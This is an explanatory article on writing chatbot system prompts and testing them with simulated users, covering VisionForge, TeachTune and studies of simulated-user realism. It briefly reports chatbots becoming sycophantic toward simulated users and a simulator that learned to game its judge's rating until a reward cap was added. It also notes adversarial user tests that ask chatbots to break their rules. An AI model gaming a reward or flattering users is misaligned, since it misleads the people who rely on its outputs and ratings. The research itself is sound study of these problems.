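# Specifying Chatbot Behaviour with Simulated Users and Automatic Prompt Rewriting

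## What it takes to tell a chatbot how to behave

A chatbot built on a large language model gets its general abilities from training and its particular job from a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the software gives the model before the user types anything. A system prompt might state that the chatbot tutors algebra students and must not give away answers, or that it handles refund requests for an airline and must promise nothing outside the refund policy. Because system prompts are written in ordinary language, teachers and university offices now design chatbots without programming them. They need to write a behaviour specification, which is a statement of what the chatbot should and should not do that is precise enough for the model to follow.

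People have mostly written such specifications out and tried them, or collected examples of good and bad behaviour for software to learn from. *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving* (Park, Zamfirescu-Pereira and Kulkarni, 2025) proposes another method, called Visionary Tuning. A language model plays the user, the designer watches and reacts, and software rewrites the prompt based on what went wrong. The paper's tool for this is VisionForge.

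Park and colleagues define a system prompt as an instruction "designed to override any user instructions". The override isn't guaranteed, because the model processes the system prompt as text along with everything else it receives. Qian Yang, a Cornell researcher interviewed in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, explains that a prompt biases a model towards the outputs a person wants without changing the model itself. This makes prompting convenient, but it also makes the improvement less stable than that from slower techniques that need a lot of data.

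### Why a conversation is harder to govern than an answer

Someone who asks a language model for a single summary can read it and ask again if it is bad. But a chatbot's designer is not there when people use it, so the instructions have to work for messages the designer never saw, arriving in any order.

The instructions also have to hold throughout a long conversation. With each new message, the model receives the system prompt again, followed by the whole conversation so far, so the instructions stay the same length while the rest grows. In a small example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), researchers told a model at the outset to begin every reply with the letter r. It did so in its first reply but not in its fourth or tenth.

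Broader measurements agree with that one conversation. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark with conversations of 50 turns, found that compliance fell as conversations went on, even where the only rule came in the first turn. When the experimenters added or replaced rules at random points, compliance dropped by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li's group suspected that models attend less to the system prompt as later text accumulates, but this mechanism has not been established. Training can slow the drift. *DIAL* (2026), a method for adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, held up better over ten turns after its developers trained it on longer contexts.

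Users also push against the instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) used 239 handwritten test cases with real system prompts from two public collections of chatbots. In some of these cases, the user asks for what the system prompt forbids. Another 504 cases use demonstrations of unrelated tasks to distract the model.

Most users are not trying to break anything, but they still cause trouble by saying part of what they want and adding the rest later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions, such as an arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs, and split each one into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction at once to 65% with the pieces. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations.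 Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then build on it when it was wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attributed the drop to misread intentions rather than a lack of ability, and reduced it by adding a component that turns vague user messages into explicit instructions.

The models in the snowball experiment date from spring 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may differ for newer ones. The bigger problem for a designer is that most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task widened a great deal. A chatbot that did well in one test conversation can therefore fail in the next, even when the same user wants the same thing.

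### Knowing what one wants, and finding words that work

Park and colleagues split the designer's problem into articulation and implementation.

Articulation means knowing what one wants well enough to state it. A person can love a film genre, for example, and still be unable to say what about the directing, casting or themes makes one film work and another fall flat. Critics with decades of practice often cannot say either. Chatbot designers may likewise recognise a bad reply on sight without ever having thought of a rule against it.

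Designers seem to have particular trouble specifying what a chatbot should avoid, or at least they write it down less often. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 214 chatbots that 87 educators in higher education built during an online course on AI. Apart from 27 prompts left as the unedited template, every prompt named something the chatbot should do. Only half of the 214 contained a prohibition or a limit on scope in the educator's own words, although the course had taught this and the template had a place for it.

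Implementation means getting the model to act on the statement, and even a clear statement can fail at this stage. Some of the educators' chatbots gave complete answers to users who were supposed to work them out. Xiao and colleagues found that in 92% of those failures, the system prompt already contained an instruction not to give direct answers. Outside the classroom, such failures can cost money. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in which a tribunal made Air Canada pay a refund that its chatbot had promised.

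Prohibitions have a history of backfiring with language models. Before developers began training models on human feedback to follow instructions, the words in a prompt strongly influenced the words in the output, even after a "don't", so banning a topic could bring it up. That training helped, but in early 2025 Park and colleagues still considered it difficult to make models avoid things effectively. Prompts are also unpredictable in general. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting, notes that the same prompt can produce different responses on different attempts, and that a slight rephrasing may change them again.

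The two difficulties are easy to confuse in practice because a bad reply looks the same either way. The designer has to decide what should happen if the system prompt left the case out, or reword the instruction if the prompt covered the case and the model did not follow it.

### How non-experts went about it in 2023

The influential paper *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023) studied ten people as they tried to build a tutorial chatbot. J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira, who later co-wrote the VisionForge paper, wrote it with colleagues including Yang. Four of the participants were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. They all used BotDesigner, a tool the researchers had made for building chatbots using only natural-language instructions to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. BotDesigner also let them test how well a chatbot handled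 unexpected messages.

According to Schmidt Sciences, which quotes the paper, the participants could explore prompts opportunistically but struggled to make systematic progress. They rarely tested prompts systematically. In Xiao and colleagues' summary, they judged a prompt from a single trial and overgeneralised from how they would instruct a person. They treated GPT-3 politely, as if it were a person, and were reluctant to repeat an instruction even after the researchers had told them that repetition worked. According to Yang, they felt that repeating themselves was rude.

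The tip about repetition was for GPT-3, and there is no reason to assume it applies to current models. The testing habits have persisted. Xiao and colleagues studied transcripts from February 2025 to July 2026, from educators who had already been taught to evaluate AI output. Even so, the educators repeatedly tested and refined only 14% of their chatbots, casually explored another 39%, and did no substantive testing on 19%. The median educator held three test conversations. *Botender* (2025) similarly reports, from earlier research, that non-experts often focus on editing a prompt for a single scenario.

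Among the educators' 36 chatbots that reached end users, the ones with more test conversations did not fail less often, though 36 is a small sample. The educators' tests had covered 91% of the ordinary uses that later turned up, but only 6 of the 23 adversarial patterns, which included fishing for answers and getting the chatbot to ghostwrite. Xiao and colleagues plausibly suggest that a teacher testing a chatbot naturally plays the cooperative student rather than one looking for a shortcut.

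### Three routes to a specification

The most direct method is to write the prompt by hand. The designer drafts it, types some messages as a user might, reads the replies and edits. This takes no data or programming, and the designer controls every word. But the testing covers only the messages the designer thinks to type. Park and colleagues describe engineers' process as brute-force trial and error, with much of the feedback coming from expensive real-world interactions.

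A designer who has labelled examples can use a supervised method instead. Each example has a label or a score, such as "acceptable" for a chatbot's reply or three stars for a film. Software then either adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels or, in the case of a prompt optimiser, searches for a prompt that scores well on them. Labels partly solve the articulation problem, since a person can mark a reply as wrong without being able to explain why. But the method needs data, which a designer starting on a new chatbot usually lacks, and Park and colleagues add that the patterns a machine finds in the data may not be easy to interpret.

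Visionary Tuning is meant for cases where such data are sparse or missing. A simulation generates conversations, a person comments on them, and a language model uses both to revise the prompt. Park and colleagues call the first phase self-playing and the last self-improving. The name comes from a leadership metaphor in which the developer has the vision and the model, like a team, carries it out. Some earlier systems also combined self-play with self-improvement, but they typically ran automatically and often used the generated conversations as training data. Visionary Tuning puts a person between the two phases and produces instructions in ordinary text, which the designer can read and edit like a handwritten prompt.

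### The loop in outline

VisionForge applies the method to forbidden behaviours, things the designer wants the chatbot never to do. (The paper calls them "anti-behaviors".) The chatbot under construction is the target chatbot, and one pass goes like this:

1. The designer enters an initial system prompt and a forbidden behaviour, which can be a word to avoid or an action that the chatbot should never recommend.
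2. VisionForge sets up a simulated user, which converses with the target chatbot without any typing by the designer.
3. At each exchange VisionForge checks whether the forbidden behaviour has occurred, and if so it flags the conversation.
4. VisionForge traces the flagged conversation back to a trigger, meaning the user message or topic after which the forbidden behaviour appeared, and drafts an instruction for handling that trigger.
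5. A language model works the collected instructions into the original system prompt.

The designer can then put the new prompt through the same steps. Simulated conversations are supposed to help with articulation by showing the designer unforeseen situations, and automatic rewriting is supposed to help with implementation.

"Human comment" involves different amounts of work in different applications of the method. A VisionForge designer chooses the forbidden behaviour, can edit the description of the simulated user, and decides when there have been enough conversations. Flagging, tracing and rewriting run without the designer. In the paper's other application, which predicts a film critic's ratings, the human contribution is the critic's star ratings and comments on five films, and the comments themselves become the rules.

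### A professor's assistant

Park and colleagues explain VisionForge with an invented example. Prospective graduate students want to know about Professor Rachel Shah's research and mentoring style, but she has a strict policy of no contact about admissions. A developer wants to build an assistant that answers the students' questions and never suggests contacting her.

The rule fits in one sentence, which would probably be enough for a human receptionist. It is harder for a chatbot to follow because "ask the professor" is such a natural way to end a helpful answer about a professor. The rule also doesn't specify whether the assistant may give directions to her office or help a student draft an introductory email. Simulated students raised both office visits and introductory emails in the paper's user study, which included a similar task about a real professor who had given her permission.

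Before the first simulated conversation, VisionForge checks every forbidden behaviour against a short list of guidelines. One of these requires that users making important decisions be advised to consult multiple sources or professionals, and the developer's first wording of the ban conflicts with it. For such conflicts, VisionForge suggests a version that names other sources or professionals to turn to, and the developer edits the wording several times before settling on it. The developer started with something the assistant must not say, and already has to think about where it should send students instead.

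## Letting a model play the user

VisionForge checks the forbidden behaviour before it simulates anything, because some bans are likely to fail however well the designer words them. Developers tune commercial models to be helpful and harmless, and a system prompt is unlikely to override that tuning. Park and colleagues added three guidelines. The first is the rule about consulting several sources or professionals, which the ban on contacting Professor Shah conflicted with. The second requires a chatbot to give accurate information and admit what it cannot know, and the third requires it to reject requests for hate speech, discrimination, or harm based on someone's identity.

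For each guideline, VisionForge prompts a language model for a yes-or-no judgement on whether the forbidden behaviour complies. If the answer is no, VisionForge suggests a new wording that depends on the guideline. For example, when a ban conflicts with the accuracy guideline, the new wording has the chatbot explain that it can't provide real-time information. As a result, designers can't use VisionForge to make a chatbot lie or produce hate speech.

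The rewording also affects everything that follows, because VisionForge checks the simulated conversations for the reworded behaviour. If a designer accepts a careless suggestion, VisionForge will flag the wrong behaviour.

### Two chatbots in conversation

VisionForge then creates a simulated user to talk to the target chatbot. It shows a language model the chatbot's system prompt and asks it to write a system prompt for the user. For Professor Shah's assistant, the model proposes Ana, who is interested in the professor's research. The developer edits Ana's description before starting, and can try other personas later to steer the conversation towards different topics.

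A persona can be very short. Park and colleagues wrote one in three sentences to test a similar assistant. Their persona, Ana, is a prospective graduate student who wants to know whether she and the professor would be a good fit, and who tries to get as much information as she can.

The suggested persona comes from the chatbot's system prompt, so it is likely to resemble the user the designer already had in mind. The educators described earlier tended to play cooperative students when testing their chatbots, and a suggested persona could be just as cooperative unless the designer asks for a more difficult one.

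The two chatbots then talk on their own. As soon as VisionForge detects the forbidden behaviour, it flags the conversation and starts a new one. Each conversation therefore yields at most one failure, and nobody sees what the chatbot would have done next. In the Shah example, VisionForge flags four of the first five conversations, and the developer stops there because those give enough triggers to work on.

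Park and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the check that raises their flags, so it is unclear how reliable the flags are. A similar tool, *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025), gives some idea of how difficult such checks are. It uses GPT-4o to detect breakdowns, which are points where a conversation becomes hard to continue. Measured against human annotators' labels, GPT-4o misclassified about a third of 1,950 English chatbot messages and 16% of 3,200 Japanese ones. In the English set it caught 82% of the breakdowns, but 28% of its alarms were false.

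"Breakdown" is a vague category, though, and a chatbot telling a student to email the professor is probably easier to spot. The hard cases for VisionForge would be ones the ban doesn't clearly cover, such as giving directions to her office.

### How many conversations are enough

Park and colleagues describe the simulation as randomly sampling the space of possible conversations. They report, without giving figures, that self-play alone was not enough for many of the prompts they tried, and they suspect that this sampling depends on having a simulated user. In ordinary user testing, the variety of conversations depends on who takes part. A designer can instead give simulated users different goals to reach situations that are rare among real users or only come up late in a conversation.

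Suppose a chatbot shows the forbidden behaviour in 5% of conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in five simulated conversations is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the designer needs at least 59 conversations, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

| Share of conversations with the failure | Chance of seeing it in five runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
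| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

These figures hold only if the check catches every failure. If it missed 18% of failures, as GPT-4o did with the English breakdowns, 72 runs would be needed instead of 59.

Five conversations were plenty to test the first prompt for Professor Shah's assistant because it failed so often. They would be a much weaker test of an improved prompt. If a chatbot still suggested contacting the professor in 45% of its conversations, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that it wouldn't do so in any of the five.

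### Why the persona changes the odds

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent of one another and as varied as real users' conversations. Simulated conversations can easily violate this. Suppose the 5% failure rate arises because one user in 20 asks for the professor's email address, and the chatbot always gives it out. If Ana never asks, the designer can run 59 conversations with her, or 5,900, and never see the problem. If she does ask, the first conversation reveals it. So with one persona picked at random, the chance of finding the failure is 5%, no matter how many conversations the designer runs. With 59 personas picked independently, the chance is back up to 95%.

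Randomness in the model's wording doesn't solve this. Language models choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, repeated conversations are almost identical, so 59 runs test little more than one would. A higher temperature makes Ana phrase her questions differently but may not give her a reason to ask for an email address.

Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi (2026), in *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, compared 10 handwritten personas used ten times each with 100 generated personas used once each. In the email example, switching from 10 personas to 100 would raise the chance of finding the failure from 40% to over 99%. Their experiment used a Japanese chatbot that interviews people about travel, and it measured the effect on vocabulary. With the generated personas, the simulated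 users used 2,282 different content words, up from 1,917, while their total output stayed about the same length. When the researchers also made half of the generated personas long-winded and half terse, message lengths varied more than twice as much as with the handwritten ones.

Nakano and colleagues did not count how many faults the extra variety exposed. They considered a count impractical, partly because a conversation with a faulty chatbot may break down after the first problem. They argue that varied messages make problems easier to find, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test this.

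A large set of personas may not differ in ways that matter. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Generators* that asking a model for "diverse personas" typically produced people clustered around stereotypes, with few extreme or unusual combinations of traits. They instead had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code that generates the personas, and kept the versions whose personas gave the widest spread of answers to questionnaires. On questionnaires not used in this process, the best generator scored 0.82 for coverage of the possible answers, compared with 0.65 for a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with diversity as its goal. These scores don't measure whether the personas also behave differently towards a chatbot.

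ChatChecker provides more direct evidence about failures. Mayr and colleagues generated ordinary personas and deliberately challenging ones, then ran them against two chatbots in batches of ten conversations. The challenging personas raised the average number of conversations containing a breakdown from 6.8 to 9.2 out of ten for a tourist-information chatbot, and from 3.8 to 6.6 for an assistant that helps people set goals. By the formula above, a tester of the second chatbot would need seven conversations with ordinary personas for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakdown, but only three with challenging ones.

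Challenging users also talked to the goal-setting assistant for longer, which gave it more chances to fail. Conversation length explains only part of the difference, since breakdowns per chatbot message also rose, from 0.03 to 0.13. These counts come from the same error-prone detector, but Mayr and colleagues read conversations themselves and confirmed that the challenging users had caused relevant breakdowns.

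With difficult personas, the share of flagged conversations no longer estimates how often the chatbot will fail in real use. If every simulated student demands the professor's email address, a flag rate of four in five is a poor estimate of the failure rate with ordinary students. Paglieri and colleagues defend this trade-off for stress-testing, on the grounds that rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures. They are probably right when the aim is to find things to fix, but a designer who wants to know whether a chatbot is ready for release needs a sample closer to its real users.

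### Building a student in TeachTune

VisionForge leaves the choice of personas largely to the designer. *TeachTune* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) gives designers more structure. It is for teachers who build tutoring chatbots and want to see how the chatbots handle different kinds of students.

The researchers began by interviewing five middle school science teachers in Korea, who tested a tutoring chatbot by typing messages as students. A thorough review typically took them about 15 turns. They found writing the messages laborious, and they often mixed several students in one conversation, writing as a shy student at one moment and an active one the next. Two said afterwards that they had not thought to keep the students separate.

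In TeachTune, a teacher builds each simulated student separately. For a lesson on solids, liquids and gases, the teacher ticks which of six facts the student already knows, then rates how strongly the student would agree with 12 statements, such as "I believe I can learn well in a science course." The statements cover four traits that the interviewed teachers considered important: commitment to goals, motivation, belief in one's own ability, and academic stress.

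The profile drives the student's replies in three steps:

1. **Interpret.** Before the conversation, a language model turns the 12 ratings into a written description of the student, which the teacher can edit.
2. **Reflect.** During the conversation, a model works out which of the six facts the tutor has explained or the student has shown they understand, and adds these to what the student knows.
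3. **Respond.** A model writes the student's next message from the updated list of facts, the description and the conversation so far.

The last step's instructions tell the model to forget everything else it knows about the subject and to answer questions beyond the list with "I don't know" or "I can't remember". The student can therefore learn during the lesson, but the traits stay fixed, so even an excellent tutor can't make a bored student interested.

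The teacher specifies the chatbot's behaviour as a flow diagram. Each box pairs something the student might do with an instruction for the chatbot. For instance, if the student explains the three states of matter well, the chatbot should praise them and ask for a real-life example. A separate model reads the conversation and selects the box that applies.

TeachTune generates six messages at a time and marks the active box in the diagram as the conversation proceeds. Unlike VisionForge, it doesn't flag problems automatically. The teacher reads the conversation, decides what is wrong, changes the diagram, and runs the same simulated students again from the beginning.

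The simulated students sometimes take on the chatbot's role. In a sample conversation that Jin and colleagues show on TeachTune's project page, the student ends three of six messages as a chatbot would, by inviting the tutor to ask any other questions. Repeating phrases like this reduces the variety that more conversations are supposed to bring.

### Whether teachers recognised the profiles

Jin and colleagues tested whether the simulated students came across as their profiles specified. Five characteristics at three levels each give 243 possible profiles, from which they chose nine that were as different as possible. Ten teachers read an interview and a lesson with each student, and could also chat with the student themselves. They then guessed the student's profile without having seen it.

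The teachers judged 93% of the facts correctly on average, and the median error across the nine profiles was 5%. For the traits, the median error was 1.3 points on a scale with a range of 12, but the average error for one trait of one student reached 4.9. One student knew all six facts but answered half-heartedly, so the teachers underestimated how much that student knew. They overestimated another, who knew only half the material but sounded confident.

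To see what the Interpret step contributed, the researchers created versions of the nine students that received the raw ratings instead of a written description. Teachers guessed these students' knowledge more accurately, with a median error of 1.7%, but this was partly because the students openly described their own traits, saying things like "I have a low motivation". The teachers also found them less believable, and the difference was statistically significant for most of the nine students.

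Accurate guessing is a questionable goal on its own, since a simulated student that recites its settings would do very well. The test also uses teachers' expectations as its standard, so it doesn't show whether real students with these profiles would behave the same way.

### What thirty teachers did with it

For the main study, Jin and colleagues randomly divided 30 teachers into three groups of ten and gave them up to an hour to build a tutor for many kinds of students. The first group could only chat with the tutor directly or run single-turn tests, in which a teacher enters a set of student messages and sees the tutor's reply to each. The second had the full version of TeachTune. The third had simulated students who could vary in knowledge but not in traits. Because repetitive answers had made the simulated students less believable in the earlier test, the researchers raised the temperature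 for student replies from 0 to 1 and told the model to vary how it said "I don't know".

Teachers with the full version reported considering an average of 4.9 different student profiles while designing their tutor, compared with 2.9 in the knowledge-only group and 2.2 in the group without simulated students. Both differences from the full version were statistically significant. Automating the conversation seems to have done little to broaden the range of students teachers considered unless they could also vary the students' personalities.

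However, the researchers counted profiles from the teachers' own reports, on a form that asked about the same knowledge and traits as TeachTune's profile builder. This may have inflated the count for teachers with the full version, who had already been thinking in those terms and could look up the students they had made.

Jin and colleagues also summarise the study as showing a lower task load. The significant differences were in physical effort and time pressure, between the full version and the knowledge-only version. The full version was not significantly less demanding than having no simulated students.

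Simulated students did not clearly improve the chatbots. Two education experts talked to all 30 tutors and rated them for usability and for how well they handled differences in students' knowledge, motivation and circumstances. The full version had the highest average on every measure, but none of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was for motivation, where the full version averaged 17.4 out of 21, compared with 15.6 without simulated students. With only ten teachers per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so we still don't know whether seeing more kinds of students leads to a better tutor.

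The teachers did not clearly prefer one way of testing either. On a seven-point scale, they rated direct chat 5.6 for usefulness, automated conversations 5.3 and single-turn tests 4.5. They used direct chat early on, and also to try a particular question or follow one path through the diagram. Single-turn tests were useful for checking one box after a change. Teachers turned to automated conversations once a basic tutor worked and they wanted to find cases they had not thought of. Some complained that they could not intervene in these conversations.

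Jin and colleagues watched six more teachers use the full version. One said she would have needed another 20 to 30 minutes to come up with her own conversations. Another watched her tutor chatbot talk with a simulated student who knew the material but lacked confidence, and changed the chatbot's instructions so that it asked questions step by step instead of explaining everything.

That teacher knew what to do about the problem she saw, but in another case she did not. When she tested the message "stupid robot", her tutor thanked the student, returned the compliment and said goodbye. She found this awkward but could not think of a better reply.

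## How closely simulated users resemble real ones

A chatbot that copes well with simulated users may still fail with people, because language models playing users tend to be wordier, friendlier and easier to please. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the difference. None of them tested VisionForge's simulated users, but VisionForge creates its users in the most common way, by prompting a general-purpose model, and the studies found that users made this way resembled real people least.

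### What simulated users write

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones in 16 domains, from job applications to mental health. A model summarised what each real user was trying to do, such as create a résumé, and seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. Six of the simulators used one of three general-purpose models, prompted to play either "a human user" or a persona suited to the task. The seventh was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages.

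Real users typed an average of 150 words per conversation, while the averages for the six prompted simulators ranged from 309 to 2,102. The prompted simulators also praised the chatbot more and told it more about themselves, and most of them made far fewer grammatical errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that these simulated users are easier for a chatbot to deal with, so tests that rely on them may overestimate how well it performs with real users.

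With all three models, tailoring the persona to the task made simulated users even less realistic in the personal details they revealed. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance from real users' behaviour rose from 50 to 78, on a scale where 0 means an identical pattern and 100 means no overlap. VisionForge also tailors its personas to the chatbot, so Ana may explain who she is more than a real student would.

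The more important difference for a designer is in what users ask for. In the job-application conversations, users simulated by GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve a résumé, while real users mostly wanted the chatbot to write or edit one. If a university's careers chatbot must not ghostwrite, simulated students who only want advice will hardly test that rule. Some of the educators in Xiao and colleagues' study discovered that real users do test it.

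UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, partly because it was trained on data from one of the two collections that supplied the test conversations. But it wrote only 90 words per conversation and used a much narrower vocabulary than real users. Unlike real applicants, it also didn't mention past clients or co-workers when applying for jobs.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users the harder task of standing in for particular people. In their experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots about topics including their emotional wellbeing and something controversial. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment playing each participant, using their demographics, values and stated wishes for how AI should behave. Another model scored both sets of user messages from 1 to 10.

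| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy (praising the chatbot, agreeing without reason) | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Relationship-seeking (treating the chatbot as a friend) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal values and experiences | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating the persona description word for word | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Naturalness (informal, terse, imperfect) | 7.3 | 2.3 |

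The simulated users favoured familiar topics like remote work and universal basic income. Only real users brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, or Israel and Palestine, which models with safety training avoid raising. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real users were. This difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real users' conversations varied most.

### How the chatbot behaves with them

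A chatbot responds to what the user writes, so unrealistic users change the behaviour the designer is trying to observe. In PRISM-X, the same chatbots were more sycophantic, more specific and considerably more opinionated with simulated users than with people.

The conversations also developed differently. Simulated users were more relationship-seeking than real users from their first message. Their sycophancy started low, because there was nothing to agree with yet, but it jumped after the chatbot's first reply and then kept rising. Real users' sycophancy rose only gently. In their conversations, when either the user or the chatbot became more sycophantic, the other tended to do the same at the next turn. With simulated users, the chatbot became slightly less sycophantic after the user became more so.

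These statistical associations are small, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to stop a chatbot from flattering users. A real user and a chatbot could gradually lead each other into flattery over a long conversation, and simulated conversations might never show this.

### Whether they lead to the same conclusions

Unrealistic messages would matter less if simulated users still led to the right conclusions about a chatbot. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SimulatorArena* with 909 conversations, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing a document. In these, 107 people talked to nine AI assistants and rated them out of ten. GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks, and GPT-4o also rated the assistants in those conversations.

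Dou and colleagues averaged the human and simulated ratings separately within 27 groups for each task, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level (for tutoring) or document type (for documents). They then measured how similarly the two sets of averages ranked the groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. With a basic prompt, agreement was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt included a profile of the user.

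This agreement is useful, and a simulated tutoring conversation with a profile cost only 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one. However, the profiles came from the same users' real conversations, which the designer of a new chatbot doesn't have.

Agreement on averages is also weak evidence of agreement in single conversations. Dou and colleagues found 34 cases in which two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of these only one of them reached the right answer. In PRISM-X, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the participants did, but they identified a given participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

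Simulated users may be good enough to choose between two chatbots that differ clearly. Repeatedly adjusting one chatbot to do better with simulated users is riskier. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an experiment. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. The copies differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One practised with a model prompted to play a user, and another with the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

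The copy that practised with the role-playing model raised its score in conversations with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks and compared their replies, they preferred this copy to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the copy that practised with the simulator trained on real messages to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the other copy 57.3% of the time.

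Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing more realistic, and measured the results on a benchmark built from real conversations. An assistant trained with plain role-playing beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's opening message raised this to 60%, and adding personas such as an impatient user raised it to 61%. Training with the simulator built from real messages gave 68%. A larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement, whereas a larger simulator trained on real messages raised the figure to 75%. This suggests that designers can't rely on more capable models alone to fix the weaknesses of role-playing.

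The experiment shows that an assistant can improve by 20 points with simulated users and seem no better to real ones. It doesn't show that prompts tuned on simulated users fail with people, because rewriting a system prompt is a milder intervention than retraining a model, and a VisionForge designer can read each new rule and reject it. Letting people try the finished chatbot, as Park and colleagues did in a crowd test, is a more direct way to check a prompt.

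### Attempts at better simulated users

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated students from many methods with real students in maths tutoring conversations, looking at their language, behaviour and understanding. Prompting also did poorly here, in both human and automated evaluations. Training on real students' messages worked much better, though the simulated students were still limited. TeachTune relies on prompting, so its simulated students may have similar weaknesses.

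A designer who can't train a model can still use real conversations to write better prompts for the simulated user. For SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues showed GPT-4o real conversations next to simulated versions and asked how the real users differed. After ten rounds they had more than 60 traits, which they condensed into just under 30 for each task. The best tutoring profile described only how the student interacted, such as message length and how often they asked for clarification. It cut the simulated student's average message from 90 words to 24, while real users averaged 16. Adding more kinds of detail made GPT-4o less likely to follow the habits in the profile.

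However, a profile drawn from a finished conversation can also reveal how the conversation ended. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) cites SimulatorArena as an example of this practice and uses a shop assistant to illustrate the danger. In the example, the old assistant recommended two products equally often. One recommendation led to a sale 80% of the time and the other 20%, so half of all conversations ended in a sale. Developers then train simulated customers on these conversations, each labelled with whether the customer bought, and give half of the simulated customers the label "bought". A new assistant that always recommends the better-selling product would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones, because the label determines the outcome before the assistant replies.

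A persona who "ends up frustrated" has the same flaw. The simulated user will get frustrated however good the replies are, so the designer can't tell whether a new prompt has helped. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend specifying traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, and letting the user's mood depend on what the chatbot does.

They also trained a simulator to work out the user's current mood, mental effort and intention before writing each message, using only the conversation so far. Its conversations averaged 4.8 turns, close to the 4.3 of real users, while a model prompted with a summary of the whole conversation averaged 8.6. But the trained simulator refined its requests step by step less often than real users did (30% against 48%). TeachTune uses a simpler version of the same idea, a list of facts the student knows that grows only as the lesson proceeds.

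Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to pass for a particular person. Given some of the person's earlier messages, a second model compared the person's real next message with the simulator's and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the simulator's was to be the real one. The simulator's reward increased with this rating, up to a cap of 5. The cap was meant to discourage the simulator from writing messages that the judge rated as more human than real ones, which it had learned to do in early experiments.

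No people took part in the training, but 360 took a similar test afterwards. For chatbot conversations, they mistook the simulator's message for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a version given only ordinary training on real messages. For Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. But participants judged one message at a time, so a simulator could pass this test and still, over many conversations, raise the wrong topics or raise some topics too rarely.

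### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Unrealistic users can be good at finding failures, as ChatChecker's challenging personas were, but estimating how often failures will happen requires realistic users. If Professor Shah's assistant tells a simulated student to email the professor, its prompt allows that reply, even if the student's question was stilted. The designer can read the conversation, decide whether a real student might ask something similar, and type a shorter, blunter version of the question to see if the assistant replies the same way.

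The overall failure rate also depends on how common each kind of user is. It is the average of the chatbot's failure rates with each kind of user, weighted by that kind's share of conversations. Suppose the assistant wrongly suggests contacting the professor to 40% of students who ask outright how to reach her, but to only 2% of the others. If 30% of real students ask outright, the assistant's failure rate with real students is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2%, or 13.4%. If only 5% of simulated students ask outright, its failure rate in simulation is 3.9%.

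With 59 simulated students drawn at random, the designer would still have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, but the problem would probably look less than a third as common as it is. Running more simulated conversations would make the estimated failure rate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

The designer could correct the estimate by giving more weight to simulated students who ask outright, but this requires data on how many real students do so. It also assumes that the chatbot fails equally often with real and simulated students who ask outright, which is doubtful given how differently the chatbots in PRISM-X behaved. The correction is impossible if no simulated student asks outright.

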